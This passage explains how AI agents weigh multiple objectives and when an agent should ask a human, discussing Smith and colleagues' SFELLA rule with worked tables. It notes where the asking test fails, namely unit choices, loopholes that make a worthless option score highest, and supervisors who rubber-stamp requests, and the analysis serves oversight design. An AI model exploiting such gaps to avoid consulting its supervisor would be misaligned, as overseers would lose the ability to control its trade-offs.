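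Short lists can also leave out the compromise. If the list has room for one option from the menu, B is the best, because it never scores below 60% of the highest score. If there is room for two, the best pair is A and C, because the better of the two never scores below 91% of the highest score. The person choosing from that list would see only the two extremes.

The fractions also depend on the zero point. The method requires positive rewards, which a designer might ensure by adding a constant to all of them. Adding 100 to every value on the menu raises B's worst result from 60% to about 98%, although the options haven't changed. A designer who saw only the 98% figure might conclude that B would satisfy everyone.

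Whoever receives the list makes the final choice. In the health example, that would be the organisation's staff, not the women waiting for a call. The people who prepared the 200 policies also influenced the choice, because the algorithm could recommend only policies from that set.

### Asking when the rules disagree

All these methods settle the trade-off before the agent acts. Smith and colleagues would instead have it consult a person when its concave rule vetoes what the linear sum would choose and it has no other usable plan. Suppose an agent that uses SFELLA can either take one action or do nothing, which scores 0:

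| Action | Linear sum | SFELLA | Does the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −0.5) | 4.5 | 1.1 | No, it acts |
| (2, −3) | −1 | −18.0 | No, it does nothing |
| (30, −3) | 27 | −15.7 | Yes |

The agent asks only about the last action, where a large gain comes with a serious loss. This saves the person's time, but it works only if someone is available and waiting is safe.

The agent doesn't ask about many other disagreements. On the menu, the linear sum picks A and SFELLA picks B. Because B is a usable plan, the agent takes it without asking, even though its supervisor might have preferred A, whose total is 5 units higher. A designer could also have the agent ask whenever two plausible values of p lead to different choices. With the government values of 0 and −0.4, it would ask whether to take B or C. This would mean more questions, and a supervisor who gets too many may start approving everything.

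The test also depends on units. If the designer measures objective 2 in units ten times as large, (30, −3) becomes (30, −0.3). The action's SFELLA score is then 3.1, and the agent goes ahead without asking. The test also doesn't catch errors that give a bad option the highest score under both rules. In the earlier example, a loophole made a worthless option look like (25, 1). That option scored highest under both the linear sum and SFELLA, so the agent would have had no reason to ask.

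Smith and colleagues acknowledge a rival approach, in which the agent treats conflicts between human values as uncertainty about which action people would prefer, without an explicit list of competing objectives. When the agent is uncertain enough, it asks people. Smith and colleagues doubt that this removes the need to model the objectives separately, but they don't test either approach experimentally.

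They also suggest that the answers could help tune the agent's goals over time. Each answer is a choice between two options, like the ones Pardeshi and colleagues learn from, but the negative values require the exponential soft minimum instead of a power mean. If the supervisor approves (30, −3), the soft minimum's strength setting β must be below about 0.23, which rules out C on the menu. If the supervisor refuses, β must be higher, which rules out A. After enough answers the agent would seldom need to ask, but it would then apply one supervisor's view of the trade-off to everyone its actions affect.
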